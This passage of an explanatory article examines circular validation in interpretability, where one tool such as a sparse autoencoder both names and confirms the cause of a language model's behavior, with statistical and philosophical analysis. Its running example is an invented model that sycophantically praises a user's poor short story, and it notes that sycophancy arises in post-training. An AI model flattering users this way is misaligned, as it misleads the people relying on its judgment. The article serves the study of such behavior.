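# Circular validation in interpretability: when one tool both names and confirms the cause of a model's behavior

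## How a tool names the cause of a model's behavior

Interpretability research studies what trained AI models have learned and why they behave as they do. Much of the work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, looks for what inside a model produced a particular output. A researcher picks a behavior, applies a tool to the model's internal computation and reports a cause, which then has to be checked. Circular validation occurs when the check relies on the same tool, because the two results can then agree even if the reported cause is wrong.

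Suppose a user pastes a muddled short story into a chat window, mentions having worked on it for two years, and asks whether it is ready for publishers. The model replies that the story is masterful. Its developers did not intend it to praise poor work, and they want to know why it does.

### From activations to latents

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how these lists build up in the transformer, the design that most current language models share. Each layer takes a running total, called the residual stream, as input, computes something from it and adds the result to it. Because the layers' contributions are added together, it makes sense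 to ask what the total at a given layer is made of.

A single neuron's value is rarely easy to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that a model stores each concept as a direction, a pattern of values across many neurons, and fits in more directions than it has neurons by letting them overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others, and any tool that builds on it has the same limitation.

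A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a tool. It is a separate network that researchers train on the first model's activations in order to pull the overlapping directions apart. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector $h$ and computes one number for every unit in a large dictionary:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $c_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The list of all the $z_i$ is the sparse code, "sparse" because nearly all its entries are zero for any given token. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the code:

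$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each unit of the dictionary is a latent, and $d_i$ is the direction that the latent contributes when it is active. Training adjusts the weights to make the following sum small, on average, over a great many activations:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers usually fix every $d_i$ at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions.

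*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this two-part objective to small models such as Pythia-70M. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Up to 35 percent of the variance was therefore left out of the reconstruction, and no latent can be used to name a cause in that part.

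The objective also contains no term for what the model goes on to write. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, similarly notes that training pushes an SAE toward accurate and sparse reconstruction, which is separate from whether it has recovered a particular structure. A latent is therefore a possible component of the activations, and further evidence is needed to show that the model's behavior depends on it.

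### How a latent gets its label

A newly trained latent has only an index number. A person or, far more often, another language model writes its label after looking at texts that activate it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a typical procedure. The labelling model receives ten documents that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and ten that do not, and must infer how the two groups differ.

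In the invented case, one latent is strongly active while the model writes its verdict on the story. This latent is most active on gushing fan letters and fawning replies to employers, and stays at zero on recipes and court reports. The labelling model labels the latent "flattery". The researcher reads the label and names the flattery latent as the cause of the praise.

Labels are cheap enough that researchers can label thousands of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labelling and scoring 540 latents for about $50, including $45 for scoring. In one form of scoring, a language model is given the label and a sentence and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in the sentence. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus grade activating passages from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). They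 examined four latents this way, which they had picked for being easy to interpret, and found that the strongest activations matched the labels well and the weaker ones less well. They had more trouble determining how reliably a latent responds whenever its concept is present.

Automatic labels can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), GPT-4o labeled the most predictive latent for each of a range of classification tasks. Some of the labels were incorrect, and some of the latents were unrelated to the meaning of the task they helped to solve. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis, and they class it as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. By that standard, the label "flattery" would be weakly supported. Fan letters and fawning replies are full of warm praise, so a latent that responds to any warm praise, deserved or not, would have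 activated on the same documents and quite possibly received the same label.

### Probes, steering, ablation and attribution

An SAE learns its own dictionary, and people interpret the entries afterwards. With a probe, the researcher first chooses a property, then collects examples with and without it and trains a simple classifier to distinguish them using only the model's activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe learns a direction $w$ and a threshold, and classifies an activation vector by whether its component along $w$ exceeds the threshold. A researcher who suspected insincerity could train a probe on sincere and insincere compliments and run it on the reply about the short story.

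A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain information that predicts the property, but not that the model uses this information. Later layers may not depend on it, and the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are most productive for generating hypotheses to test causally.

Those tests work by changing activations while the model runs. Steering strengthens a direction. In the simplest version the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation vector; with an SAE, the researcher can instead clamp a latent, which means holding it at a chosen value. Ablation removes a direction's contribution. For a single latent, one formula covers clamping and ablation:

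$$h' = h + (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i$$

Setting the new value $z_i'$ high steers the model toward whatever the latent stands for, and setting it to zero ablates the latent. The rest of $h$, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, stays the same.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. The same model had a latent labeled "sycophantic praise", which closely resembles the invented flattery latent. According to United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, clamping it to five times its normal level produced an exaggerated form of the behavior.

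Ablating millions of latents one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the result instead. Attribution is that estimate. The researcher picks two possible next tokens and takes the difference between the scores that the model gives them. The gradient $g$ of this difference records how much it would move for a tiny change in each activation. The attribution of latent $i$ is then

$$a_i = z_i \,(g \cdot d_i)$$

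or, in words, how active the latent is, times how sensitive the output is to its direction. If the rest of the model responded in a straight line, this would equal the effect of ablating the latent. Real models bend, so it is an approximation.

Templeton and colleagues compared latents' activity and attribution with the effects of ablating them, using a prompt that asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Sacramento was the right answer and Albany the alternative. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active latents. A latent for the Los Angeles Lakers ranked 70th by activity and one for California ranked 97th, though both were among the five with the largest ablation effects. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact numbers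 should not be given much weight. But it does show that strong activity is a poor guide to influence, and the researcher in the invented case singled out the flattery latent only because it was strongly active.

### Three levels of cause

"Why did the model praise the story?" combines several questions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) groups the methods for answering such questions by whether they examine features of the input, components inside the model, or the training data. The answers can be called the prompt cause, the internal cause and the training cause, respectively.

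Suppose that, in the invented case, the model gives a less favorable verdict when the user leaves out the two years of work. That remark is then a prompt cause. Suppose also that while reading the remark, the model enters an internal state that pushes its reply toward praise, and that the reply becomes sober when researchers remove the state. The state is then an internal cause. Finally, suppose the model developed this state because human raters gave higher marks during training to replies that pleased them. Those ratings are a training cause, and a realistic one, since Barez and colleagues write that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, arises mainly in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text.

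All three answers are true because each describes a different point in the same causal chain. Training created the disposition, the remark triggered it, and the internal state then produced the reply, so two researchers who give different answers may not disagree.

Evidence for a cause at one level does not establish a cause at another, though. If the praise fades when the remark is deleted, the remark matters, but a flattery latent is only one candidate for the internal state responsible. Even a successful ablation would not show where that state came from. The most direct test of a training cause is to retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the behavior goes away, and Zhang and colleagues note that the cost of retraining is the main obstacle. An SAE reads activations, so the cause it names is an internal one. Showing that the raters taught the model to flatter requires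 separate evidence about its training.

### Discovery and confirmation

Researchers use a method to propose a cause for a behavior in the discovery step, then test the proposal in the confirmation step. The proposal can come from almost anything, including a list of the most active latents, a ranking by attribution, a probe or a hunch, because a bad proposal does no harm if the test can reject it.

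Templeton and colleagues separated labeling a latent from testing its effect on the model when they studied one that seemed to respond to errors in code. They first noticed it firing on a misspelled variable name in a short Python program. It also fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. They concluded that the latent responds to bugs, but noted that these tests did not show how it affects the model. To find out, they clamped the latent high, and the model reported an error in a program that had none. When they clamped it to a large negative value and gave the model a faulty program, it predicted the output that a correct one would have given.

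How much a confirmation step can establish depends on the kind of evidence it gathers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with refusal, when a model declines harmful requests, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. If activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that intervening there has an effect under the conditions tested, but not that those activations are *the* mechanism of refusal. A claim about one particular reply is higher on the ladder because it concerns what the model would have done on that prompt had its activations been different.

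The researcher in the invented case makes a claim of this last kind, that the flattery latent caused this praise of this story. The evidence so far is that the latent was active and has a label, and this evidence belongs on the lowest rung. According to Joshi and colleagues, it would stay there even if the label correctly predicted the latent's activity on unseen text, because such a prediction does not confirm any causal role.

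### Behaviors that nobody planned

A confirmation step is easiest to judge when someone already knows the right answer. Researchers sometimes plant a cause in a model, then score a tool on whether it finds that cause. The reference answer is the statement of the cause that they treat as correct when scoring. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between known and unknown answers for SAEs too. On synthetic data, researchers can compare the learned dictionary with the one that generated the data, but on a real language model they have only a proposed interpretation, which they must validate some other way.

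Developers usually have no reference answer for the behaviors they most want explained. As Barez and colleagues put it, developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. Nobody wrote a flattery rule into the invented model, so developers can't consult its code or an engineer to find out whether the SAE has picked out the wrong latent, or the right latent under the wrong label.

The label's plausibility makes this worse. "Flattery" is what a person would guess on reading the reply, and an explanation that matches the guess feels confirmed before anyone has tested it. Barez and colleagues complain that the field pays more attention to whether explanations are understandable than to whether they are faithful to the model, which favors persuasive explanations. With no reference answer to compare the label to, only the confirmation step can show whether it is right, and the most readily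 available evidence for that step is more output from the SAE that proposed the flattery latent.

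## When agreement is guaranteed, inflated or earned

Suppose the researcher uses that output anyway. They run the SAE again on the reply about the short story, find that the flattery latent is again the most active, and note that a second analysis has confirmed the first. The second run was almost certain to agree, and it would point to the same latent whether that latent responds to flattery or to any warm praise, deserved or not.

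### A definition

Two analyses agree for a good reason when each detects the true cause of the model's behavior. In circular validation, they agree because the result of the confirmation step depends on the discovery step in a way that doesn't involve that cause.

One way to check for this is to hold the model and the true cause of its behavior fixed, and to imagine that the discovery step had gone differently. The SAE might have started its training from other random numbers, or the labelling model might have hit on another word. If the confirmation step would then have favored the new answer, it is circular. In symbols, let $C$ be the true cause, $D$ the cause that the discovery step names and $R$ the cause that the confirmation step supports. There is no circularity if

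$$P(R \mid C, D) = P(R \mid C)$$

which means that someone who already knew the true cause could not predict $R$ any better by learning $D$. Many tests return only a pass or a fail. For those, the question is whether a wrong cause passes more easily because this particular tool proposed it.

Such dependence comes in degrees, and the likelihood ratio measures how much evidence survives it:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{the named cause is real})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{the named cause is not real})}$$

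Multiplying the odds that the named cause is real by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a researcher is 60 percent confident in the flattery latent, which is odds of 3 to 2, and a real cause would pass the test nine times in ten. If a wrong cause would pass only one time in ten, the ratio is 9, and a pass raises the researcher's confidence to 93 percent, so the agreement is earned. If something the two steps share lets a wrong cause pass six times in ten, the ratio falls to 1.5, and a pass should raise confidence only to 69 percent. A researcher who still reports 93 percent has an inflated result. If the reference answer is simply a copy of the SAE's output, agreement is guaranteed whether the cause is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 60 percent.

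### Why certain agreement supports nothing

The argument for that last case has two premises:

1. A result supports a claim only if it would have been less probable had the claim been false.
2. When the reference answer is a copy of the tool's output, the tool agrees with it whether or not the named cause is real.

So the agreement is not evidence that the named cause is real. Anyone who disagrees has to reject the first premise, because the second is true by construction.

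In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo builds an account of statistics on the principle that a result is "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with a claim and could hardly have found flaws in it. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions: the data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have had a high probability of doing worse if it were false. A copied reference answer meets the first condition perfectly but cannot meet the second.

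Mayo's opponents in statistics reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They hold that all the evidence in a set of data lies in how probable the data are under one hypothesis compared with another, so it doesn't matter whether someone thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the data. Mayo thinks it matters a great deal, because a search through enough hypotheses will often find one that fits well by luck. The two sides would therefore disagree about how strongly the original activations support the label "flattery", which the labelling model fitted to them afterwards. But both would agree that the SAE's agreement with a copy of itself is no evidence for the label, because that result has a probability of one under every hypothesis.

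A ratio of 1 does not count against the flattery latent either. The latent keeps whatever support it had from the first analysis, but counting that support twice is a mistake.

The words "had the claim been false" also need care, because a claim can usually be false in many ways. In an example Mayo borrows, one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it gives unlimited support to the claim that 90 percent of swans are white over that hypothesis. But it is only weak evidence against the possibility that 30 percent are white. Similarly, if a latent is active on fan letters and inactive on recipes, that is strong evidence against the hypothesis that it responds to cooking. The pattern is just as probable if the latent responds to warm praise, so that is the alternative to test against. A researcher who computes the ratio against an alternative nobody proposed can get an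 enormous number from a test that doesn't rule out the plausible one.

### How a circular reference answer penalizes a better tool

Circular scoring also distorts comparisons between tools. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 unplanned behaviors, an SAE identifies the right cause for 60, but nobody knows which 60. The benchmark's makers have no better source, so they use the SAE's answers as the reference answers, and the SAE scores 100.

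If a rival tool is right on 80 of the behaviors, its errors are independent of the SAE's, and the two tools never give the same wrong answer, then the 100 behaviors divide as follows.

| | Rival right | Rival wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAE right** | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| **SAE wrong** | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The rival matches the reference only where both tools are right, so it scores 48. Of the 52 points it loses, 32 are for behaviors that it got right and the SAE got wrong. A perfect tool would score 60. A near-copy of the SAE that was right on just 55 behaviors and repeated 35 of the SAE's 40 errors would score 90.

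Without the independence assumption, the rival could score anywhere from 40 to 60, depending on how much the two tools' successes overlap. A tool that is independent of the SAE and right on a fraction $a$ of behaviors scores $0.6a$, so the benchmark still ranks two such rivals correctly. It fails when it compares the SAE, or a tool resembling it, with other tools.

Researchers who evaluate search engines have met this problem in practice. They need relevance judgments, which record the documents that answer each query, and language models can now produce these far more cheaply than people can. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects that whatever writes the answer key sets a ceiling on measurable performance. A search engine that finds good documents missing from the key loses points for them, as the rival does for its 32 corrections. In Soboroff's view,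 scoring a system against another system's output measures how similar the two are. In an extreme case, published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues marked as relevant a random selection of the documents that the competing engines had retrieved, and the best engines looked like the worst. Later work attributed this to the scores measuring popularity, since documents that many engines had found were the most likely to be relevant, while the best engines succeed by finding documents that others miss.

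*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which one tool both ranked search results and graded the rankings. The team took the search systems from a 2024 competition and re-sorted each system's results with Umbrela, a program that uses a language model to grade documents. Human assessors found that the re-sorting improved the results, so Umbrela's grades do carry information, but they were unreliable for evaluating the re-sorted systems. Umbrela gave twelve of these systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while human judgments put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela's scores and the human judgments also differed on which of two systems was better for 18 percent of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

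Soboroff allows one exception, when the model writing the answer key has information that the systems under test lack, such as human judgments on the same queries. An SAE's answers could likewise serve as a reference after someone had corrected them with outside evidence, though their reliability would then come from that evidence.

### What the two steps can share

Circular validation takes several forms, which differ in what the discovery and confirmation steps share. The table below orders them by how easily a wrong answer can fail the confirmation step.

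| What the steps share | Example with the flattery latent | What could still expose a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The output | The SAE's answer serves as the reference answer | Nothing |
| The data | The label faces the documents that suggested it | A label that does not fit even those documents |
| The instrument | The same SAE reads new documents | New documents that activate the latent but do not fit the label |
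| The labels or the judge | One language model writes the label and also grades it | A mismatch too plain for that model to miss |
| A background assumption | An SAE and a probe both treat a concept as a direction | Any error that does not come from the assumption |

Only a shared output makes agreement certain. In all the other rows the likelihood ratio can stay above 1, because a wrong cause still has some chance of failing. The order of those rows is a rule of thumb, since a false assumption at the bottom of the table may lead two tools to the same wrong answer whenever that assumption matters, while shared data can be nearly harmless. Mayo accepts that the same data can sometimes both suggest a claim and test it stringently. If there were only three possible causes, and deleting one of them ended the praise in all of 500 trials, it would matter little that the researcher had picked that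 cause from the same trials. It would matter more with thousands of latents to choose from, because one of them is far more likely to fit the trials by chance.

Testing on new documents rules out agreement by luck, but it doesn't correct faults in the SAE. If the SAE's dictionary merges flattery with deserved praise, it will merge them in the new documents too.

Evidence from search evaluation suggests that a language model that grades labels is often not an independent judge, though it looks like one. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that using one model both to retrieve documents and to judge them would inflate the scores, possibly to perfection. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) cites experiments in which language-model judges clearly favored search systems built on language models. According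 to Dietz and colleagues, models also tend to prefer text from their own family, even where people see no difference in quality. They suggest taking a majority vote among several models and excluding any that share a lineage with the system under test, but they add that models from different companies train on overlapping text and may still share a bias. Adding a human reviewer doesn't solve the problem either if that person sees the model's verdict first and approves it without checking.

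The bias can be reduced. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents an automatic method for grading reports, found that its scores held up in a test for circularity when the judge came from a different model family and had to tie its judgments to source documents. The nearest equivalent for SAE labels would be to use a grader from another company and require it to point to the words in a text that justify its verdict.

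Background assumptions are the hardest to notice because researchers seldom write them down. In a 2026 audit of ten interpretability papers that make causal claims, Lin and Liu found none with a section on the assumptions those claims need. The papers tended to present ablation effects or scores such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so. Lin and Liu hand-picked the papers, so the audit does not show how common this omission is. But nobody can check whether a second method shares an assumption that was never stated.

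### Labels checked on their own examples

The most common way to present a latent is to show its label next to the texts that activate it most. Mechanistic Validity, a framework for judging claims about the inner workings of neural networks, calls this evidence circular in its *Case Study* of SAEs, because the label came from those same texts. It rates SAE latents as a class near the bottom of its scale because evidence is missing, but adds that many may well be real and that a few strong ones have better support.

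Whether the check makes agreement certain depends on the claim. The latent is certain to be active on these texts, because the researcher selected them for activating it. The label is very likely to describe the texts, but this isn't certain, since a labelling model can write a label that doesn't fit its own examples, and a second look would catch this. The researcher is interested in whether the latent responds specifically to flattery rather than to warm praise in general, and the check gives no support for this because both labels fit the examples. The likelihood ratio for that claim is 1, while the ratio is above 1 for the less interesting claim that the label describes the texts.

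Mechanistic Validity goes too far in one respect. It considers a latent labeled "deception" and says it would be circular to count the latent's failure to activate on deceptive text as refuting the label, because activations defined the latent in the first place. That is true for the texts used to choose the label. But the latent could easily fail to activate on other deceptive texts, and that would count against the label. Testing on new text with the same SAE therefore belongs in the third row of the table, where agreement is inflated but can still fail.

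The project recommends more demanding tests. One is to check whether the "deception" latent stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases, which resemble deception without being deception. Another is to have an independent method predict the concept before anyone looks at the activations. For the flattery latent, the obvious test case is sincere praise of excellent work, where a latent for flattery should be weak but a latent for warm praise should be strong.

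### Repeated measurements

The researcher's second run of the SAE raises a different difficulty, because scientists repeat measurements all the time and are right to do so.

An example from epistemology separates the good uses from the bad. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each day she reads the gauge, believes the reading, and notes that it matches the contents of the tank. After many days of matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation because Roxanne knows beforehand that nothing she sees will count against the gauge, yet she expects to end up with support for it if it is reliable. Titelbaum appeals to an old principle that rules this out: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." Checking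 the tank with a dipstick could support the gauge, because the result might contradict the reading.

Some philosophers deny that using a source to support its own reliability is always wrong. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, William Alston argued that people can use sense perception to justify the belief that sense perception is reliable, provided that they may trust their senses without first proving them trustworthy. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, also oppose a blanket ban on reasoning like Roxanne's, and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to handle the troublesome cases. Titelbaum too doubts that such circularity is always vicious, since some of our confidence in perception surely rests on past perceptions. But perceptions can conflict. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and a second look can contradict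 the first. Roxanne's readings cannot contradict her beliefs about the tank, because they are her only source for those beliefs. So even if a source can sometimes be used to support its own reliability, her method and the researcher's are still open to the objection that the check could not have failed.

Repetition does support other claims. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the flattery latent might have been active in one reply by a fluke of wording. If the researcher generates fifty new replies to the same story and the latent is active in forty-eight, a fluke is no longer a plausible explanation, but what the latent responds to is still just as unclear. Training a second SAE from a different random start tests whether the latent depends on accidents of training. Mechanistic Validity reports that most of a typical dictionary overlaps little from one such run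 to the next, so a latent that reappears has passed a test it could have failed, although the two SAEs still share a method.

### Circularity without shared data

Mikail Rubinov, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, describes a form of circularity that new data cannot fix. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, illustrates it with the male goldeneye, a duck that courts by throwing its head back and pointing its bill at the sky, and that from some angles looks like a rabbit with feathers. A scientist who did not consider ducks could use sound statistics to show that a photograph of the bird matches the skvader, the winged hare of Swedish myth, better than it matches a cat, a fox or an ordinary rabbit, and more photographs of ducks would strengthen that result.

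*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) defines a circular analysis as one that accepts a model because it passed a test it was almost certain to pass. If the finding was really noise, new data will expose the error because the noise will be different. Rubinov uses the term "circular analysis of knowledge" for cases where something already known is mistaken for a discovery. This error will recur in new data because what was already known will still be there.

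The same measurement on the same data can look like a discovery or not, depending on the rival explanation it is tested against. Rubinov measured how strongly a made-up brain network displayed a "controllable core", a group of regions that need little stimulation to become active. The network scored 3.02. Random networks that kept each region's number of connections but not the known clustering of regions typically scored 2.72, with 95 percent between 2.62 and 2.88, so the core looks like a discovery. But random networks that kept both features typically scored 3.00, with a range from 2.87 to 3.12, so those two features are enough to explain the score.

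Rubinov judged that 56 percent of the suitable studies in a sample from ten journals contained at least one analysis of this kind. That figure depends on one person's reading, and Rubinov did not assess how often the fault affected a study's main conclusion.

The skvader counts as circular validation because one omission shaped both steps. The scientist forgot about ducks, so they proposed a winged hare and left out the one comparison that the winged hare would have lost. No output or data passed from one step to the other, but the steps shared a background assumption, which brought the likelihood ratio very close to 1. Rubinov's definition is broader than the one above because it covers any test that accepts nearly everything, even if the test is just poor at telling cases apart. For example, it covers a thermometer stuck at 37 degrees, which gives every patient a healthy reading but isn't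 circular.

The researcher with the flattery latent could make the same mistake on a large scale. Suppose they collect ten thousand new conversations and find that the latent is much more active in fawning replies than in neutral ones, and separates the two much better than a randomly chosen latent does. This result will replicate. But fawning replies are full of words like "masterful" and "brilliant", and a simple count of such words might separate the two groups just as well. Until the latent outperforms that count, the researcher may have shown only that fawning replies contain more compliments.

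### Repeatability, overfitting and confirmation bias

Circular validation is easy to confuse with three more familiar ideas, one of which is repeatability. A tool is repeatable if it gives the same answer each time, as a fuel gauge stuck on "full" does. Validation becomes circular when somebody takes this repeatability as a sign that the answers are correct.

An overfitted model has adapted to accidents of its training data and so does badly on new data. Circularity is a fault in the check that should expose this. Mayo recounts a case that had both. Between 2007 and 2010, more than a hundred patients signed up for trials at Duke University in which a statistical model would be used to choose their chemotherapy. Developers normally test such a model on samples held back from its training. According to a student who raised the alarm, the Duke developers kept only the test samples that fitted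 the model best, removing over half of the original samples. This made the test circular, because the model's success on a sample determined whether it was included. When researchers at another cancer center kept the training and test samples properly apart, the model predicted no better than chance.

Circular validation is different from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Confirmation bias may well tempt a researcher into a circular check, but a check can be circular without it. If an SAE proposes causes and a script scores them against the SAE's own answers, the pipeline is circular even if it is fully automated. And a researcher who badly wants the flattery latent to be the cause can still run a test that could show it isn't. Mayo points out that sincerely trying to find flaws in a claim is not enough to make a test severe. Rerunning the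 same SAE gives the same answer whether the researcher is looking for flaws or trying to win an argument.

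## Reusing the data that suggested the cause

When the discovery and confirmation steps share data, a researcher can calculate how strongly they will agree by chance. Suppose the researcher collects 100 prompts in which users show the model their own work, scores each reply for flattery, and searches the SAE's dictionary for the latent whose activity best matches the scores. The best match has a correlation of 0.4. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher chose the latent for having the highest correlation on these same prompts, and some latent would have ranked first even if none were related to flattery.

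### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. A brain scan records activity in around 100,000 small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and researchers often pick out the voxels that respond to something before studying them more closely. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warn about "double dipping", using the same data to make a selection and then to analyze what was selected. Double dipping distorts the results unless they would be independent of the selection in data with no real effect.

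In one demonstration, volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team used all the scanning runs to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. It split the data only after this selection, training a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the volunteer's task with over 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. The team got equivalent results when it replaced the scans with random numbers.

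The precaution came too late, because the team had already used the test runs in choosing the voxels. When the team chose voxels without them, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75 percent and remained statistically significant. Only the finding about object type was therefore real, though the two had looked equally convincing.

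Strict statistics during selection do not prevent this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, properly correcting for the number of voxels, and then used the same data to test whether A and B differed. A sound test at the 5 percent level would have found a difference in about 5 of 100 simulations, but this one found it in 20. The selection had found the right region, but noise affected which voxels at its edge were included, favoring those that happened to be high in A.

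The team also checked all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. It found at least one double-dipped analysis in 57, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. It did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because some of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

### Choosing one latent out of thousands

An SAE's dictionary gives a researcher as many candidates to choose from as a brain scan does. To see how large a correlation chance alone can produce, suppose the dictionary has $p = 16{,}384$ latents, all independent of one another and none related to flattery. The researcher correlates each latent's activity with the flattery scores on $n = 100$ prompts.

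For any one latent, the correlation $r$ averages zero over repeated samples, with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} \approx 0.1$$

A correlation of 0.4 in either direction is therefore about four standard deviations from zero. A normal distribution gives that a probability of about 1 in 16,000. This would be remarkable for a latent that the researcher had picked beforehand, but among 16,384 latents, about one should reach it by luck:

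$$p \cdot P(|r| > 0.4) \approx 16{,}384 \times \frac{1}{16{,}000} \approx 1$$

So the largest correlation in the dictionary should be near 0.4. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, give a limiting law for large samples, from which it follows that

$$\max_i |r_i| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln p - \ln \ln p}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{19.4 - 2.3}{100}} \approx 0.41$$

A more exact calculation for small samples uses the fact that $r^2$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$. With this distribution, the formula that Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017) derive in *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models* gives an average maximum of 0.40, and about 95 percent of searches would produce a maximum between 0.36 and 0.46.

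On 100 fresh prompts, the same latent's correlation averages zero again. The researcher's choice depended only on luck in the old prompts, and the new prompts do not share that luck. If $\hat{\imath}$ is the winning latent and $r'$ is a correlation on the new prompts, then

$$E[\,r'_{\hat{\imath}}\,] = 0$$

with a standard deviation of 0.1, as for any other unrelated latent.

The size of the dictionary has only a weak effect on the chance maximum, because $p$ enters the formula only through its logarithm. With 34 million latents, as in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the maximum would be about 0.53. The number of prompts matters more, and quadrupling it to 400 would lower the maximum to about 0.2.

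On the original prompts, a correlation of 0.4 is almost no evidence for the top-ranked latent, because a dictionary of unrelated latents would nearly always have produced a similar correlation. Suppose the researcher then requires a correlation above 0.3, in the same direction, on 100 fresh prompts. A latent whose true correlation is 0.4 would pass about 87 percent of the time and an unrelated one about once in 800, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of around 700. Even a real latent will usually have a lower correlation on the fresh prompts than in the search, because chance tends to inflate the correlation of whichever latent ranks first.

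### When the latents are correlated

Real latents are not independent. For example, a dictionary may contain several latents for praise that are active on much of the same text. Gong and colleagues show that in the simplest case, when every pair of latents has the same correlation $\rho$, each latent's chance correlation splits into two parts. One part is specific to that latent and is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The other is shared by all the latents, so searching among them cannot increase it. At $\rho = 0.5$, the expected maximum falls from 0.40 to about 0.33.

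Correlation confined to groups of latents makes less difference. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables, first all independent and then with half of them correlated with one another at 0.8, and concluded that the distribution of the maximum did not depend very strongly on the correlation. This is because the expected maximum depends on the logarithm of the number of independent latents. Even if overlap left the dictionary with only a tenth as many effectively independent latents, the expected maximum would be about 0.35.

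The assumption of normal distributions is more likely to fail, because a typical latent is inactive on most text. If one reply has an extreme flattery score and a latent happens to be active only on that reply, the two can correlate very strongly. A permutation test doesn't need this assumption. The researcher shuffles the flattery scores among the prompts, finds the largest correlation in the dictionary, and repeats this many times. Shuffling breaks any real link with flattery but preserves the latents' overlaps and non-normal distributions. Gong and colleagues also use permutation for variables with an arbitrary pattern of correlations.

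### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to divide the prompts before looking at them, choose a latent on one part and test it on the other. Researchers can then explore the first part as informally as they like and still apply ordinary statistics to the second, as Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) explain in *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of methods for testing hypotheses that came from the data.

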